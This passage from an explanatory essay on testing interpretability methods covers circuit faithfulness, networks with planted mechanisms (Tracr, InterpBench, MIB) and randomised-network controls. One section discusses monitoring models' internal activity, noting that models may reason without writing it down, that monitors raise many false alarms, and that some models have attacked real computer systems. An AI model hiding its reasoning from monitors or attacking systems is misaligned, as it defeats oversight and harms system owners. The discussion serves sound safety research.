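No test of the final output can distinguish quicksort from mergesort, or any other two procedures that perform a task perfectly. A finer-grained task rules out a rival procedure only if that procedure behaves differently on some input.

A network's mistakes sometimes help distinguish between hypotheses about its mechanism. Suppose two networks add two-digit numbers, one by carrying digits and the other by estimating the size of the sum. When the first goes wrong, it may miss a carry and answer 81 to 27 + 64, while the second is more likely to answer 90 or 92. Errors can't provide this evidence if the network never makes any, or if both hypotheses predict the same ones.

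The remaining option is to count the effects of interventions as part of the behaviour to predict. This separated the two sorting programs, but it can also fail to distinguish between candidate circuits. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, patching experiments on a toy network favoured one set of nodes over all others, but several circuits with those nodes and different connections got the same scores. The experiments used only four inputs, so finer experiments might still have found a difference.

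A test can also be too fine. To match every probability on every prompt, an explanation must include the small interference effects that Shlegeris wanted to leave out. The full network passes every such test but explains nothing. Researchers therefore have to decide which differences matter for the explanation's purpose.

### How accurate does an explanation need to be?

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A Google DeepMind team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

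One of the new priorities is monitoring models' internal activity. Lindsey worries that models increasingly reason without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a less reliable guide. A monitor can be useful without a correct account of the mechanism, as long as its signal keeps predicting bad behaviour in the situations where people use it. That is difficult when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one run in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 99% of those runs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it catches 99 of the 100 bad ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms are real. The monitor could still help as a first filter if a person or another system checks the flagged runs. Lindsey does not consider the team's current tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

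The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including cases in which they attacked real computer systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" or which parts of the context influenced it. Investigators may not need a circuit to find out which parts of the context mattered, because they can change the context and run the model again. But a claim about what the model was "thinking" concerns how it reached its output on one occasion, and a signal that is right on average could be wrong about that occasion. Ruling out a dangerous behaviour altogether requires even more, because if an account covers 87% of a score, another mechanism could produce the other 13%.

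## Trying the tests on networks whose mechanism is known

To know how much passing a test should raise our confidence in a hypothesis, we need to know how likely true and false hypotheses are to pass. We can't measure either probability on GPT-2, because nobody has an independent record of how it picks a name. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that many published circuits fail strict tests, but without such a record we can't tell whether the circuits or the tests are wrong. Researchers therefore also try their methods on networks in which someone has deliberately put a mechanism.

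Suppose such a network has 1,000 edges, 20 of which form the true circuit. A search method returns 116 edges, including 18 of the true ones. Its true positive rate is 18/20, or 90%, and its false positive rate is 98/980, or 10%. A stricter threshold would lower both rates. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random edge in the true circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. A perfect method gets 1 and guessing gets about 0.5. A method with a high AUROC can still return a poor circuit, since only 16% of the edges returned in this example are true ones.

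### Compiling a program into weights

One way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write its weights directly. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs in a language called RASP into transformer weights. Each RASP operation either changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, or selects some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

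The tiny network that Miller and colleagues used came from this compiler. Its program outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x":

1. At each position, write 1 if the character is "x" and 0 if not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the 1s and 0s at the selected positions.

On "xacx", the first step gives 1, 0, 0, 1 and the last gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr determines how the operations depend on one another and which values each can take. It builds an MLP or attention block for each operation, assigns the blocks to layers, gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, and fills in the weight matrices. This program needs a residual stream of only 14 numbers, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the result of the first step, and one holds the answer.

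We know the mechanism without any experiment, because every weight comes from a known line of the program. Which edges count as the circuit can still depend on the replacement values, as Miller and colleagues found. But the network is very unrealistic. Most of its weights are zero, no two variables share a direction, and it has no layer normalisation. Anyone could read the variables one by one from the residual stream.

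Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A sorting program, which finds each number's place by counting the smaller ones, also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The original network had a separate direction for each possible place in the list, while the compressed one seems to have used a single direction and varied the size of the value. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network reached its answers. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

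### Training a network to follow an algorithm

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers by gradient descent to follow a given algorithm. It builds on an earlier method that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to a component. The earlier method patches both the variable and the component, and penalises the network if its output then differs from the algorithm's, but it doesn't constrain the other components. Suppose component A should compute $3x + 2$, but B also adds $x$ to the output and C subtracts it. On an input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Patching in A's value from an input of 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. Patching in B's value from the same input gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although B should have no effect. The earlier method misses this because it never patches B.

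Gupta and colleagues add it. Their training minimises the errors in three experiments:

| Experiment | Output the network should give |
| --- | --- |
| Patch a component that has a role in the algorithm | What the algorithm gives after the matching change |
| Patch a component that has no role | The usual correct answer |
| Patch nothing | The usual correct answer |

The benchmark contains 86 small networks. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens, and one follows a simplified version of the name circuit. The team trained the main 16 networks until each one passed both patching experiments on every validation example.

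To confirm the planted circuits, the team patched each component and counted how often the answer was wrong. In the name network, this happened 48–100% of the time for components in the circuit and at most 0.1% of the time for the rest. In networks trained without the extra penalty, components outside the circuit often had large effects. Replacing activations with averages also separated the two groups, but replacing them with zeros did not. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit noticeably changed 75% of outputs.

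The training allows this because a component with no role may still supply a constant that the circuit needs, as the steadily active neurons did in Yavuz's experiment. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but they also consider zero ablation unreliable.

True circuits can also fail a faithfulness test. The team kept only the planted circuit and replaced everything else with averages. In the 14 main networks with classification tasks, accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100%, and a test with a pass mark of 90% would have rejected seven of the true circuits. This may be because training had patched the components outside the circuit only one at a time. When training most of the later networks, the team patched random sets of these components together. The true circuits that Geng and colleagues tested came from the later networks and did better,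 though their test used resampling instead of averages.

The planted networks' weights look much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's do. For the "x" program, the KL divergence between the histogram of one layer's weights and that of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network. A histogram is weak evidence about mechanisms, though, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy its algorithm and leave the histogram unchanged. Gupta and colleagues made a better comparison by running ACDC at many thresholds and measuring accuracy after ablating everything it rejected. Across five tasks, the results for planted networks correlated with those for normally trained ones at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for compiled networks.

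InterpBench's networks are more realistic than Tracr's, but their mechanisms are less certain. We know Tracr's mechanisms from the weights, whereas we know InterpBench's mainly from interchange interventions, which can miss false internal steps. Any test that relies on the same interventions has an advantage on networks trained using them, and the benchmark can't reveal errors that both the training and the test miss.

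### How the search methods score

Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on the 16 main networks: ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which nodes or edges to keep. For each other method, the table gives the chance that ACDC has a higher AUROC on one randomly chosen network than that method has on another. A value of 0.5 means that neither has an advantage.

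| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
| --- | --- |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.91 |

ACDC was significantly better than every method except EAP-IG. An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, did not show a clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing on nodes.

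EAP's poor result may reflect how the team trained the networks more than how well EAP finds circuits. EAP relies on the gradient at a single point, and the planted networks have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every patching experiment. A language model that still makes mistakes may not have this problem.

Some researchers instead treat circuits found by people as the correct answer. *MechRL* (2026), which trains an agent to search for circuits, uses the term "ground-truth recovery" for the share of a published circuit's components that the agent finds. Using that term assumes the published circuit is right. Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside GPT-2's published name circuit have larger effects than some inside it, so a search that correctly included them would get no credit for doing so.

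### What MIB compares

The benchmark *MIB* (2025) has two tracks. In the first, researchers submit circuits of different sizes, and the benchmark computes CPR and CMD, the two integrals of faithfulness over circuit size. In the second, they submit a way of translating activations into features and say which features hold a given variable, such as whether to carry a 1. The benchmark scores these submissions by interchange intervention accuracy.

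Both tracks use the name task, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The second track adds questions about a city's country, continent and language. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The first track also includes a small network with a planted circuit for the name task, trained in the style of InterpBench. It is the only network in the benchmark whose mechanism is known. For the other networks, a better score means only that a circuit or variable did better under intervention.

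Comparing the planted network with GPT-2 shows how much this matters. For CMD, 0 is best.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit | CMD on GPT-2's name task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| EAP with corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, varying the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

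EAP with averages is second best at finding the true edges but has nearly ten times the CMD of the best methods. *MIB* always computes faithfulness with values from corrupted prompts, which favours methods that search with the same values. The AUROC column comes from one network, and the random baseline is 0.06 away from the 0.5 expected by chance, so small differences between the AUROC scores may not mean much.

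In the second track, the original study found that DAS did best and that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports leaderboard results from November 2025. Averaging the edge scores of four search methods gave a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's name task, compared with 1.85 for one version of EAP-IG. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between data samples and got a CMD of 0.02. None of the eight new circuit methods has a result on the planted network, so these gains don't show that the methods find more true edges. At a CPR of 2.43, the circuits also favor the right name by a much wider margin than GPT-2 does.

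Two methods that extend DAS with non-linear functions improved the second track's results. For the country variable in Llama, average accuracy rose from 58% to 70%. For the carry-the-one variable, however, no reported method got above 65%, even at its best layer. The methods may be missing the variable, or Llama may add without using such a variable. The benchmark results can't settle which, because nobody planted the variable in Llama. The shared task's organisers warn that flexible methods may also find variables that the model doesn't contain, and they ask for more controls.

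### A network with nothing to find

The opposite control is a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

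The paper's own version uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights randomised. The team ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen.

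The probe is not necessarily wrong. A random network still gives different words different activations, so "terrible" can leave a trace that a probe detects. The mistake would be to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes repeating the analysis on randomised copies of the network. One standard way to compare the results is

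$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{random copies}}$$

If 3 of 99 random copies match the trained network's score, $p$ is 4/100, or 0.04. For probing, the proposed test removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The team still considers the test a very low bar.

Some intervention studies include this control. Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible explanations for tiny random networks, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues aligned an algorithm perfectly with random language models. Makelov and colleagues randomised a single MLP. Shi and colleagues instead compared published circuits with random circuits in the same trained model, and *MechRL* does the same with random circuits of equal size. That comparison can show whether the choice of edges matters, but not whether the method would also find a convincing circuit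 in an untrained network.

A random network has a mechanism in the sense that something in it causes each output. A circuit that reproduces those outputs may correctly describe their causes. The control is most useful for testing the stronger claim that the network has learned a particular algorithm.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

To apply these results to ordinary models, we need an argument like this:

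1. On networks with planted mechanisms, a test accepts true hypotheses and rejects false ones at known rates.
2. Learned mechanisms resemble the planted ones in whatever affects those rates.
3. The test will therefore have similar rates on ordinary models.

Redundancy is the first reason to doubt the second premise. Gupta and colleagues measured the effects of single components in both GPT-2 and their planted name network. The table gives the median share of wrong answers after patching one component.

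| Network | Components in the circuit | Other components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted name network | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 1.4% | 0.8% |

GPT-2 makes some mistakes without any patching, which may account for much of the 0.8%. Its first MLP, which makes nearly every answer wrong when patched, is left out. In the planted network, a researcher could find the circuit by patching components one at a time and keeping those with large effects. The same method would miss most of GPT-2's circuit, partly because backup heads compensate for the damage. The newer InterpBench training is designed to discourage backups, so networks trained that way can't show how well a test works when backups are present.

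The planted networks also have less overlap, because each does only one task. In a language model, the same neurons may help with many tasks, and a patch intended for one can disturb the others. The main planted networks also make essentially no mistakes, so they can't show whether a test would give a wrong result when a swap happens to correct one of the network's own errors. Causal scrubbing gave a sensible ranking of the 24 possible orders of adding four digits, but that program made no errors either.

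A method's failure on a planted network should be more informative than its success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which can't find accurate circuits in these small networks won't find them in the best language models. That is plausible if the planted network is an easier case, but planted networks can be harder in some respects, as EAP's trouble with small gradients shows. Lindner and colleagues similarly point out that compiled networks may lack features of real models that some methods rely on.

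We could test the second premise by making planted networks less tidy. Gupta and colleagues suggest training each network to carry out many circuits at once. We could also gradually add backup heads or interference between tasks and measure how each test's error rates change. If a test started rejecting true circuits as soon as a network had one backup head, its success on networks without backup heads would give us little reason to trust it on GPT-2.
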